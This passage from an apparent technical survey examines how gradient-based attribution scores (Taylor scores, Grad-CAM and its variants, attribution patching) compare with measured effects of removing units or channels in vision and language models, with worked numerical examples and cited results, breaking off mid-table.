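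Mishra is not fully consistent about the method for single units. The main text describes removal, whereas the limitations section names attribution patching, a gradient estimate, and adds that it failed a check against removal. The difference matters because removal subtracts two almost equal losses, so in 16-bit arithmetic a small effect disappears in the rounding. A backward pass computes the slope directly, without this subtraction. A gradient score can therefore be stable for a unit whose removal has too small an effect to measure, and more precise arithmetic would make smaller effects measurable. The measurement supports the conclusion that nobody can check such a score unit by unit with the same arithmetic, but not Mishra's broader conclusion that scoring single units is ill-posed whatever the estimator.

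Cancellation is a more serious problem for the Taylor score. Mishra took 50 groups of 100 hidden units and compared the effect of removing each group on the loss with the sum of its members' separate effects. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, which suggests that removing them should lower the loss. But removing the group raised the loss in 45 cases, and the typical size of the actual effect was about a tenth of the sum's.

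First-order scores estimate a group's effect as the sum of the estimates for its members, so they cannot represent a group effect that differs from this sum. The missing part comes from interactions between units, which can be tiny individually. Suppose that each of 100 units has a separate effect of −1, and that removing all of them together has an effect of +10.5, which matches Mishra's typical ratio. The interactions must then add 110.5. If they occur only between pairs, of which there are 4,950, an average interaction of 0.022, about one forty-fifth the size of a single unit's effect, is enough to reverse the sign for the group.

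The result has an even simpler explanation if the single-unit effects were gradient estimates. Their sum is then the first-order estimate of the whole group's effect, and the measured effect differs from it by the group's remainder. This remainder is positive when the loss curves upward, and Mishra found a difference in that direction.

Ranking units individually can still identify sets that matter. When Mishra removed the top-ranked 1 per cent of hidden units, the loss on the reasoning tokens rose by 0.70, whereas removing random groups raised it by at most 0.085. This is compatible with a median effect below the rounding limit, because a few units can have effects far above the median, as in the action expert of the driving model. The ranking may be mostly noise among the thousands of weak units and still identify the strongest ones.

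Mishra also tried to isolate units that matter only for reasoning, by subtracting their importance on matched text without reasoning. Removing the top 1 per cent by this measure raised the loss by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for ordinary importance, and the increase was also smaller at 5 and 10 per cent. This may be partly because subtracting two noisy scores adds their noise together. For attention heads, the new ranking differed from the ordinary one about as much as it differed between the two halves of the problems.

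For pruning, Mishra recommends scoring groups of at least about 100 hidden units. This makes the measurement reproducible, but it means keeping or deleting each group as a whole, and a randomly chosen group will usually contain both useful and useless units. One can instead rank single units by the Taylor score and then measure the loss change from removing whole blocks of the ranking, such as the lowest 100 units in a layer. This includes the interactions within each block, and in Llama-2-7B it takes about 110 removals per layer instead of 11,008.

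## Weighting channels for a heat map: Grad-CAM and its variants

Pruning needs one number per channel, averaged over many examples, but a heat map needs one per position in a single image, to show which parts raise the score of a class. Grad-CAM computes these numbers as a weighted sum of the channels of one convolutional layer. Like the Taylor score, it uses activations and gradients, but it averages a channel's gradients over all positions before multiplying by the activations, which reverses the sign of the result for some channels.

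### From a class score to a map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the map for a trained classifier in five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and store the activations $h_{k,i}$ of a late convolutional layer, where $k$ is the channel and $i$ the position.
2. Choose a class $c$ and run a backward pass from its logit $s_c$ to that layer. This gives a gradient for every channel at every position.
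3. Average each channel's gradients over its $Z$ positions to get the channel's weight:
$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial h_{k,i}}.$$
4. At each position, add up the activations of all channels multiplied by their weights, and replace negative sums with zero:
$$\text{map}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k\,h_{k,i}\Big).$$
5. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, enlarge the map to the size of the image and lay it over the picture in colour.

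Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, whose channels respond to parts of objects but still record where those parts are. In VGG-16 this layer has a 14 × 14 grid, so each cell of the map corresponds to 16 × 16 pixels of the input. Maps from earlier layers locate the object less well.

The ReLU in step 4 removes positions that seem to count against the class, which often belong to other objects. This improves how well the map locates objects. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright region of each map and compared it with hand-drawn boxes on ImageNet. The localization error was 59.65 per cent with the ReLU and 74.98 per cent without it.

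### Networks in which the weights are exact

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for one kind of network. In this design, the last convolutional layer feeds into global average pooling, which reduces each channel to its mean activation, and a single linear layer then computes the logits:

$$s_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i h_{k,i}.$$

CAM sums the channels using the linear layer's weights $w_k^c$. Differentiating the formula gives a gradient of $w_k^c/Z$ at every position of channel $k$, so the average in step 3 is also $w_k^c/Z$. Bachhawat (2024), in *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks*, writes out the factor $1/Z$. This factor is the same for every channel, so rescaling the map removes it, and CAM and Grad-CAM then produce the same map apart from the ReLU.

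In such a network, removing channel $k$ from the last convolutional layer lowers the logit by exactly $w_k^c$ times the channel's mean activation. The Taylor score for the logit equals this amount, because the logit is linear in these activations. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all have this design, as Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. VGG-16 and AlexNet do not, because they have several fully connected layers after the convolutions.

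A Grad-CAM weight is the rate at which the logit changes with a channel's activation. The effect of removing the channel also depends on how much activation there is to remove. If a channel has a large weight but no activation on an image, removing it leaves the logit for that image unchanged. Comparing Grad-CAM with measured removal therefore requires multiplying each weight by the channel's summed activation.

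### What averaging the gradient leaves out

In other networks, or at earlier layers, the gradient varies from position to position. Take one channel with activations $h_i$ and gradients $d_i = \partial s_c/\partial h_i$, and write $\bar h$ and $\bar d$ for their averages over the $Z$ positions. The definition of covariance gives

$$\sum_i h_i d_i = Z\left[\,\bar h\,\bar d + \operatorname{cov}(h,d)\,\right], \qquad \operatorname{cov}(h,d) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(d_i-\bar d).$$

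The left side is the Taylor score for the logit. A positive value means that removing the channel lowers the logit, to first order. Before the ReLU, the channel contributes $\bar d\,h_i$ to the Grad-CAM map at position $i$, and these contributions sum to $Z\,\bar h\,\bar d$ over the grid. So Grad-CAM keeps the first term of the Taylor score and drops the covariance, which is positive when the channel is most active where its activity raises the logit most.

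Suppose that a channel has a 2 × 2 grid with activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and gradients (1, −1, −1, −1). The Taylor score is 4 × 1 = 4. The mean activation is 1 and the mean gradient is −0.5, so Grad-CAM's total is 4 × 1 × (−0.5) = −2. The two scores differ by 6, which is four times the covariance of 1.5. If the logit is linear in these activations, removing the channel lowers it by 4, yet Grad-CAM treats the channel as evidence against the class and subtracts 2 from the top left corner of the map. Unless other channels add more than 2 there, the ReLU sets that corner to zero, although it is the only place where this channel supports the class.

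The three negative gradients cause the reversal. They measure how the class score would change if the channel became active at positions where it is currently zero, which is irrelevant to the channel's contribution on this image.

Averaging can also give credit to a position that doesn't affect the logit. If a channel has an activation of 2 at each of two positions, and only the first affects the logit, with a gradient of 1, the mean gradient is 0.5. Grad-CAM then adds 1 to the map at both positions. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes this as a violation of the dummy axiom, a principle from game theory that a participant who never changes the result gets no credit. The violation can occur whenever gradients vary across positions, which is common in deeper networks.

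### Changing how activations and gradients combine

HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed, multiplies before averaging. Its map at position $i$ is

$$\sum_k h_{k,i}\,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial h_{k,i}},$$

so no channel has a single weight. The sum of one channel's products over all positions is its Taylor score, covariance included, and in the 2 × 2 example HiResCAM adds 4 to the top left corner. The value at a position is the first-order estimate of what happens when one sets all channels to zero there. Figurnov and colleagues used nearly the same quantity, without its sign and averaged over images, to choose which positions a network could skip.

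If a network ends in one fully connected layer, the estimate is exact. The gradients are then the layer's weights, which one can read directly, and the values of the map before the ReLU add up to the logit minus its bias. In general, the computation takes one forward and one partial backward pass, as for Grad-CAM. With several fully connected layers, neither method is guaranteed to be exact.

To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin removed the pooling before the final layer of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, because all the CAM methods in the comparison are equivalent with pooling. On PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects of 20 kinds, they measured the distance between each map and the exact contributions to the logit. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's was 0 in every class, as the algebra guarantees. Grad-CAM's distances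 show that the error from averaging occurs on real photographs as well as in invented examples.

XGrad-CAM keeps one weight per channel, but averages the gradients in proportion to the activations:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sum_i h_{k,i}\,\partial s_c/\partial h_{k,i}}{\sum_i h_{k,i}}.$$

Multiplying this weight by the summed activation gives the Taylor score exactly. In the 2 × 2 example, the weight is 4/4 = 1 and the contribution is 4. Fu, Hu and colleagues derived the weight from two requirements in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020). Sensitivity requires a channel's total on the map to equal the drop in the logit from removing that channel, and conservation requires the totals of all channels to add up to the logit.

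For conservation, Fu and colleagues provide code that checks Euler's theorem, used above to compare layers, for any layer of a ReLU network with the biases included. The theorem determines only the sum over channels. Errors for individual channels can cancel and leave the sum correct, so a correct sum doesn't establish sensitivity.

XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM give each channel the same total but distribute it differently across positions. If a channel's activations are (2, 2) and its gradients are (1, −1), its Taylor score is 0, so XGrad-CAM gives it a weight of 0 and leaves it out of the map. HiResCAM adds 2 at the first position and subtracts 2 at the second. XGrad-CAM works just as well for ranking channels, but its map doesn't show where a channel raised or lowered the class score.

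### Grad-CAM++ and positive gradients

Grad-CAM++ aims to locate objects better, especially when several of the same kind appear in an image. It drops negative gradients and multiplies each of the others by a factor that depends on the position:

$$\alpha_k = \sum_i a_{k,i}\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial h_{k,i}}\right), \qquad a_{k,i} = \frac{1}{2 + \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial h_{k,i}}\sum_j h_{k,j}}.$$

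The formula needs no extra passes, but Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, found serious gaps in its derivation. Each class gives only one equation for the factors, with one unknown for each position of each channel, so it has infinitely many solutions. The derivation also treats the factors as constants, although they depend on the activations, and it leaves out derivatives that involve two positions.

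In practice, the factors hardly vary. Lerma and Lucas ran VGG-16 on 10,000 photographs and found that most were close to one half. On one sample image they ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53, apart from outliers. Rescaling the map removes a constant factor, so the result is Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero. The outliers occur when the denominator is close to zero. They reached −1.4 million and +560,000, although there is no reason to think those positions mattered so much.

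Lerma and Lucas then took the 4,219 photographs for which the network gave the correct class a probability above 0.5. They multiplied each photograph by its heat map, so that only the highlighted parts stayed bright, and recorded the network's new probability for the correct class. The table shows the geometric mean of the ratio between the probabilities recorded with two methods' heat maps.

| Comparison | Gradients of logits | Gradients of probabilities |
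|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Positive gradients against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against positive gradients | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Positive gradients alone account for nearly all of the advantage when one differentiates probabilities, and for about 70 per cent of it (on a logarithmic scale) when one differentiates logits. "Equivalent" is therefore slightly too strong for the usual version, which uses logits. The results also vary a lot between images. The logarithm of the first ratio has a mean of about 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.65, so Grad-CAM must have done better on many images.

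Weights computed from positive gradients alone are never negative, so they cannot show that a channel counts against the class. With activations (0, 4, 4, 4) and the same gradients as before, (1, −1, −1, −1), the channel has a Taylor score of −12, and Grad-CAM gives it −6. The version with positive gradients gives it a weight of 0.25 and a contribution of +3. In a network with global average pooling, this version drops every channel that counts against the class.

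Someone comparing published results should also check the code. Lerma and Lucas found programs that are labeled Grad-CAM but use only positive gradients, and others that differentiate the probability instead of the logit.

### Replacing the gradient with measurements

Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM run the network again instead of differentiating it, which avoids errors where the class score is locally flat (saturation).

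Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, remove each channel and measure how much the class score falls. If $s_c^{(-k)}$ is the score without channel $k$, the weight is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{s_c - s_c^{(-k)}}{s_c}.$$

*Cluster-CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2023) gives this form. The weights use the measured effect of removing each channel, so they avoid the error of a first-order approximation. Dividing by $s_c$ doesn't change the relative weights, but it reverses all their signs if the class has a negative logit. Each image takes one pass per channel through the layers after the chosen one. For the last convolutional layer, this is 512 passes in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-50.

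However, step 4 multiplies the weight by the activation again, so the map does not show these measured effects directly. Suppose two channels in a network with pooling have equal weights in the final layer and mean activations of 1 and 3. Removing the second channel lowers the logit three times as much as removing the first, but its total on the Ablation-CAM map is nine times as large. Dividing each drop by the channel's summed activation would correct this, because each channel's total on the map would then equal the drop that its removal causes. The resulting weight would be a measured counterpart of the XGrad-CAM weight.

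Score-CAM, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, introduced, changes the input image instead of the channel. It enlarges a channel's activations to the size of the image, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and uses them as a mask $H_k$. The weight is the class score of the masked image minus the score of a baseline image $X_b$, such as a black one:

$$\alpha_k = f_c(X \odot H_k) - f_c(X_b),$$

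where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Every channel takes a pass through the whole network, so Score-CAM needs more computation than Ablation-CAM.

Score-CAM's weight for a channel measures whether the part of the image where the channel is active is enough to produce the class, not whether the network uses the channel. If all the weights leading out of a channel were zero, removing it would not change the network's output, but Score-CAM would still give it a large weight as long as it was active on the object.

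The same distinction applies to an example that Wang and colleagues use against Grad-CAM. They masked an image with each of three channels, whose Grad-CAM weights were 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The channel with the largest weight, active on an animal's head, raised the class score least, which they call "false confidence". But they masked pixels rather than removing channels, and they compared the weights without multiplying them by the activations. The example therefore shows that the two methods measure different things, but not that the gradient mismeasured a channel's effect.

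Following the published procedure would also produce a map close to a plain sum of all the channels. Wang and colleagues recommend class probabilities over logits, and their algorithm then passes the channels' scores through a softmax so that the weights add up to 1. Because probabilities differ by at most 1, the largest weight can be at most $e \approx 2.7$ times the smallest. With logits, this ratio has no such limit.

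Wang and colleagues tested three methods on VGG-16 with 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They kept the half of the pixels that each map rated highest and measured the average percentage by which the class score fell. The drop was 31.5 per cent for Score-CAM, 45.5 for Grad-CAM++ and 47.8 for Grad-CAM. The score rose on 30.6 per cent of the images with Score-CAM, 18.9 per cent with Grad-CAM++ and 19.6 per cent with Grad-CAM. These differences are large, but Score-CAM chooses its weights by masking the image and checking the score, which is almost the same as the test.

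*Cluster-CAM* reduces the number of passes by grouping similar channels and masking the image once per group, with the group's average activation. The map is a weighted difference between the best and worst groups, so it no longer shows the importance of individual channels. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) averages the gradient over several copies of the image that gradually fade in from a baseline. This also reduces the effect of saturation, but each copy requires another forward and backward pass.

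The table applies the formulas to the 2 × 2 example, assuming that the logit is linear in the activations and equals 10. It uses $h_i$ and $d_i$ for the channel's activations and gradients. Only the signs can be compared across methods, because each map has its own scale.

| Method | Weight of the channel | Passes per image | Total on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i d_i$ | 1 forward, 1 backward | −2 |
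| HiResCAM | none; adds $h_i d_i$ at each position | 1 forward, 1 backward | +4 |
| XGrad-CAM | $\sum_i h_i d_i / \sum_i h_i$ | 1 forward, 1 backward | +4 |
| Positive gradients | $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \max(0, d_i)$ | 1 forward, 1 backward | +1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | $\sum_i \max(0, d_i)/(2 + d_i\sum_j h_j)$ | 1 forward, 1 backward | +0.67 |
| Ablation-CAM | $(s_c - s_c^{(-k)})/s_c$ | 1 partial forward per channel | +1.6 |
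| Score-CAM | $f_c(X \odot H_k) - f_c(X_b)$ | 1 full forward per channel | depends on the image |

### A map can find the object and still misstate the channels

Many papers judge heat maps by how well they cover the object named by the class. This is a reasonable test for locating objects without training on hand-drawn outlines. But good coverage is only weak evidence that the weights reflect what the channels do, as some results for Grad-CAM itself show.

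Selvaraju and colleagues tried replacing every gradient with its absolute value. This treats evidence against a class as evidence for it, yet the error in locating objects fell from 59.65 to 58.19 per cent. They explain that most ImageNet photographs contain a single class, so the test hardly measures how well a map distinguishes between classes. A modified backward pass that lets only positive gradients through each ReLU also lowered the error, to 59.14 per cent, but made the maps worse at separating a cat from a dog.

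In Draelos and Carin's comparison, Grad-CAM was less accurate than HiResCAM but its maps overlapped slightly more with the objects. They measured overlap as the area shared by the map and the object, divided by the total area the two cover. For the modified DenseNet-121, overlap was 29.4 per cent with Grad-CAM and 28.9 with HiResCAM, and for ResNet-34 it was 31.8 and 29.1. Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of ResNet-34 maps more often called the Grad-CAM map bigger in 16 of the 20 classes, and more focused on the object in 18. Averaging the gradients seems to spread the Grad-CAM map beyond the areas the network used, which are often smaller than the object.

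If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct heat map should highlight the tracks rather than the train. Selvaraju and colleagues found a similar case when they trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, a pattern that maps outlining the whole person would have concealed. Men appeared in 78 per cent of the training images of doctors, and women in 93 per cent of those of nurses. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 per cent.

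A map can also highlight an object that plays no part in the network's decision. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. Grad-CAM still located both animals when computed for their classes, whose probabilities were below $10^{-15}$. The researchers present this as robustness, and it is useful for locating animals, but the rescaling in step 5 hides how weak the evidence for a class is compared with the evidence for others.

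A method is faithful if its maps reflect what the network computes. Draelos and Carin are right that a map's overlap with the object cannot show this. Their conclusion that only a mathematical proof can show it goes too far, because one can also test faithfulness by removing a position or a channel and measuring the result.

### Tests that change the image

Researchers usually test a heat map's faithfulness by changing pixels and measuring the effect on the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch of the image at a time and compared the changes in the score with the maps. Averaged over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM, and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, which traces the class score back to the pixels.

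CAM's correlation with occlusion is low even though its channel weights are exact in its own network. This suggests that even exact weights would score low on this test, so a low score doesn't prove that the weights are wrong. Covering a patch changes the activations of many channels at many positions, while a map of the last layer only describes how the existing activations add up to the logit. The comparison is not quite even, since CAM required a retrained version of VGG-16.

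Newer studies mostly use two other kinds of test. One masks the image with the map and records the average drop in the class's probability, as in the Score-CAM experiment. The other removes pixels one after another, starting with those with the highest values in the map (deletion), or restores them to a blurred image in the same order (insertion). With a good map, the probability should fall quickly during deletion and recover quickly during insertion.

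Two application studies from 2026 each used these tests on 200 images. *AgroVisNet* (2026) classifies plant diseases, and *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) classifies hand signs. Grad-CAM scored better than Grad-CAM++ in both studies, the opposite of what Lerma and Lucas found for VGG-16. Grad-CAM's average drop was 41.5 per cent for the plants and 53.7 per cent for the signs, compared with 61.6 and 97.4 per cent for Grad-CAM++.

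These studies multiply the image by the whole map, so the average drop favours broad maps. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and has a drop of zero, although it explains nothing. In the sign language study, the Grad-CAM++ maps covered only the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little more, so at least part of the difference in drop could come from the size of the maps. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* instead concludes that the network uses the whole hand. Deletion and insertion scores, which depend on how the map ranks the pixels rather than on its brightness, also support Grad-CAM in that study. The area under the deletion curve was 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.110 for Grad-CAM++ (lower is better), and the area under the insertion curve was 0.888 and 0.774 respectively (higher is better).

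These results may disagree with those on VGG-16 because the networks differ. Compact networks often end in global average pooling. If these two do, Grad-CAM's weights are exact in the last layer, so dropping the negative ones can only make them less accurate.

*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) also found differences between networks. It tested Grad-CAM on 90 stages of training of three architectures, with accuracies from 10 to 80 per cent. One of its measures, the correlation between a map's values and the effect of changing the corresponding pixels, showed no consistent trend as accuracy rose. Maps for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt were more faithful than those for VGG-16. The paper relates this to the networks' complexity, but for Grad-CAM the fully connected layers of a standard VGG-16 are another plausible reason.

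The choice of replacement for deleted pixels also matters, much as the reference value does for a unit. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, changing the replacement substantially altered the ranking of the methods. Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods for explaining a particular class. The other, which combines gradients with a transformer's attention, got similar faithfulness scores, but its maps looked noticeably different on scans without a lesion. Maps with similar scores evidently don't always give the same explanation.

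A simpler check is to replace trained weights with random ones and see whether the map changes. Grad-CAM passed this check in *AgroVisNet*, where randomising the classifier and the last stage of the network made the map almost uniform. This result rules out a map that merely traces outlines in the image. The check would not detect a wrong sign for some channels, because a map with that error also depends on the trained weights.

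*CAMBench-QR* (2025), a benchmark that uses QR codes, notes in its review of earlier evaluations that no method is best by every criterion. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) points out that layers, thresholds and replacement values differ between papers, and recommends reporting them along with the number of forward and backward passes. It lists causal faithfulness among the open problems.

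These image tests evaluate the finished map, after the channels have been added. A map can score well even if several channels have the wrong sign, as long as others outweigh them. To test the weights themselves, one would multiply each weight by its channel's summed activation and compare the product with the drop in the logit after setting that channel to zero. For VGG-16 this takes 512 passes through the fully connected layers per image, the same computation as Ablation-CAM.

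## Comparing the score with the effect of removal

Removing every unit to check its score is feasible for one convolutional layer, but Llama-2-7B has 352,256 hidden units, so its scores have to be checked on a sample. In some published checks on language models, gradient estimates match the measured effects almost perfectly, while in others the two are hardly related. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured and how they summarised it.

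### Checking a sample of units

A practitioner can run the check in five steps:

1. Match the removal to the score. If the score assumes a reference value of zero, set the activation to zero, and if it assumes the activation from another input, insert that one. Use the same examples, the same output and the same token positions.
2. Draw the sample. In each layer, sort the units by absolute score, divide them into fifths and draw the same number at random from each fifth. Add the highest-scoring units of the whole network.
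3. Remove the sampled units one at a time, and store the change in the output for every example separately.
4. Estimate the noise floor, the smallest change that the measurement can distinguish from noise.
5. Compare scores and measured changes within each layer first, then across layers.

Sampling 20 units from each fifth of each layer in Llama-2-7B requires 3,200 removals, which cover less than 1 per cent of the hidden units. This sample contains far more high-scoring units than a random one, which tends to raise the correlation. Estimating the correlation for the whole network requires weighting each sampled unit by the number of units it represents.

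Storing the changes separately lets you average them by the same rule as the scores. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but they estimate it by averaging absolute values across prompts, so that cancellation between prompts doesn't hide a component. In a check of the gradient, though, this difference in averaging would look like approximation error.

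Rounding is one source of noise in every measured change. To estimate its size, one can run the unmodified network twice on the same examples with different batch sizes and compare the outputs. If removing a unit changes the output by less than the difference between those runs, as with many of the single hidden units that Mishra measured, the measurement can't confirm even the sign of the score.

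The other source is the choice of examples. If the score and the measurement use the same examples, this choice affects both, and they differ only because of approximation error and rounding. If they use different examples, the check also tests whether the ranking carries over to new data, and noise limits the correlation that any score can reach. Suppose the effects measured on two halves of the data have a correlation of 0.5. By a standard formula, the effects measured on all the data then have a reliability of 0.67, and even a score equal to every unit's true average effect would reach a correlation of only about 0.82.

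Estimating an average over many units takes few examples. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimated and measured effects in language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, and tested a correction to the estimates. The estimated average improvement from the correction settled after 10 to 15 prompts. Estimating the effect of a single unit can take many more.

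The random part of the sample also puts an upper limit on how many important units have low scores. If 300 random low-scoring units all have small effects, then with 95 per cent confidence at most about 1 per cent of the low-scoring units have large ones. In Llama-2-7B that could still be more than 3,000 units. Kramár and colleagues test more units per run. They first patch the highest-scoring components individually, in descending order, to rule out false positives. Then they patch random subsets of the remaining components, patching all the components in a subset together. A subset with a large effect probably contains an important component whose score was too low, although opposite effects within a subset can cancel.

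### Which statistic to report

Rank correlation compares only the order of the units. Linear correlation (Pearson's coefficient, $r$) also depends on the sizes of their effects. It is 1 if the measured effects, plotted against the estimated ones, lie on any rising straight line, and a few very large effects can determine it almost alone. Sign agreement is the share of units whose removal changes the output in the predicted direction, and it is meaningful only for changes above the noise floor. None of the three measures changes if every estimate is too small by the same factor, so a check should also report the errors themselves, especially among the largest effects. The average error can be compared with the average size of the measured effects, which is the average error of predicting no change for every unit.

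The table shows ten invented units and two scores, expressed as estimated loss changes. Each score is wrong about a single unit.

| Unit | Measured loss change | Score X | Score Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 0.22 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| G | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| H | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
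| I | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| J | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both scores have a rank correlation of 0.88 with the measured changes, but only score Y correctly identifies the three most important units. An explanation of the network's behaviour based on score X's top three units, B, C and D, would leave out A, which matters four times as much as any other unit.

Score X is better for pruning. The three lowest units under score X are H, I and J, whose loss changes add up to 0.06. The three lowest under score Y are F, I and J, whose loss changes add up to 0.23. The linear correlations, 0.33 for score X and 0.99 for score Y, are misleading because they depend mostly on A, which is not among the three lowest units under either score.

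With more units, a rank correlation can hide worse mistakes. If a score puts $n$ units in the correct order except that it places the most important one last, Spearman's coefficient is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6}{n+1}.$$

This is 0.45 for 10 units, 0.94 for 100 and 0.9995 for the 11,008 hidden units in one layer of Llama-2-7B.

Zhang and Wang found a real case in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The gradient estimate identified 19 of the 20 heads with the largest measured effects. The head it missed, which detects repeated tokens, ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. If the other heads had kept their order, this error would have lowered Spearman's coefficient by less than 0.001.

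Researchers who use the scores to explain a model should report how many of the units with the largest measured effects also have high scores. Those who use them for pruning should measure the damage from deleting the lowest-scoring units all at once and compare it with the damage from deleting the same number of random units.

### Agreement with activation patching

Most checks on language models compare attribution patching with activation patching. These checks use the activation on another input as the reference value, so they don't directly test a score that assumes removal sets the activation to zero.

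In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) used 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification. In this task, a model reads text such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" and should continue with "Anna". The second prompt of each pair swaps the names, and the output is the difference between the two names' logits. They patched three kinds of activation: the output of an attention layer, the output of a feed-forward block, and the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. The table lists the linear correlations between estimated and measured effects.

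| Model | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.195 | 0.753 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.961 | 0.551 | 0.671 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.006 | 0.740 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.981 | 0.507 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.501 | 0.695 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.933 | 0.717 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.471 | 0.230 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.910 | 0.391 |

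The estimates were better for attention outputs than for feed-forward outputs in every model except Qwen2-7B. Noise in the measured effects can't explain the 0.006 for GPT-2 large, because the paper's own method, which modifies the backward pass, reached 0.956 against the same measurements.

The low correlations may still understate how well the estimates rank the blocks. In GPT-2 small, the estimates were particularly poor for the first feed-forward block. A linear correlation gives large values a lot of weight, so one badly estimated block with a large effect can lower the overall correlation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list only linear correlations, so their results don't show how well the estimates ordered the other blocks.

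*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) reports an older test on edges, the connections through which one component's output enters another. The test used a small transformer without feed-forward blocks as it completed the documentation of Python functions. The estimated effects of patching the edges explained 27 per cent of the variance in the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), a linear correlation of 0.52.

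The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, mainly because the points scatter widely. A fitted slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. Dividing 0.531 by the correlation of 0.52 gives a ratio of about 1, so the estimated and measured effects were about equally spread out. The slope alone therefore doesn't support Syed and colleagues' interpretation that the estimates make edges look twice as important as they are. The estimates were clearly too large for a few outlying edges, and the ones examined in detail came from the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent its input tokens.

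Even so, on two of three tasks, ranking edges by these estimates recovered previously known circuits better than ACDC, a method that patches edges one by one. The estimates can therefore be useful for selecting important edges even when the correlation over all edges is weak.

The largest contrast between two models comes from robot control. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instructions, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, reversing a direction such as "left", or deleting the whole text. They then patched the attention outputs in the part of each model that generates the movements, and measured how far the predicted movement was from a recorded demonstration.

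For GR00T N1.7, the linear correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 and the rank correlation was 0.972. For π0.5, they were 0.089 and 0.097. In several layers of π0.5, the estimated effects of reversing a direction were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were strongly negative. Excluding the reversed directions raised the rank correlation to 0.251, but the linear correlation only to 0.097.

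The reported p-values imply that the figures for π0.5 rest on about 60 comparisons. If these were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the linear correlation would run from about −0.16 to 0.33, which would rule out good agreement but not a weak relation. For GR00T N1.7, the effects of removal were largest in the early layers and shrank in later ones, so a score that captured only this decline would still correlate highly with the effects. Wulff and Cangelosi also used the estimates to choose which layers to measure, so their sample is poorly suited to finding important layers that the estimates missed.

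### Agreement with removal to zero

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured the effect of removing sparse autoencoder features. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that rewrite a language model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers set one feature to zero at every token except the first and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. The tasks included recalling capitals and languages, adding numbers and identifying indirect objects, with up to 200 prompts per task.

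They compared the effect of removal on each prompt with two predictions. The first is the prompt's Taylor score, with its sign set to predict the change after removal. The second comes from a linear probe, a regression across prompts that relates the answer's log-probability to the feature's strength at the last token. The table gives the average errors in standard deviations of the log-probability within a task.

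| Model | Correct sign: gradient, probe | Linear correlation: gradient, probe | Average error: gradient, probe |
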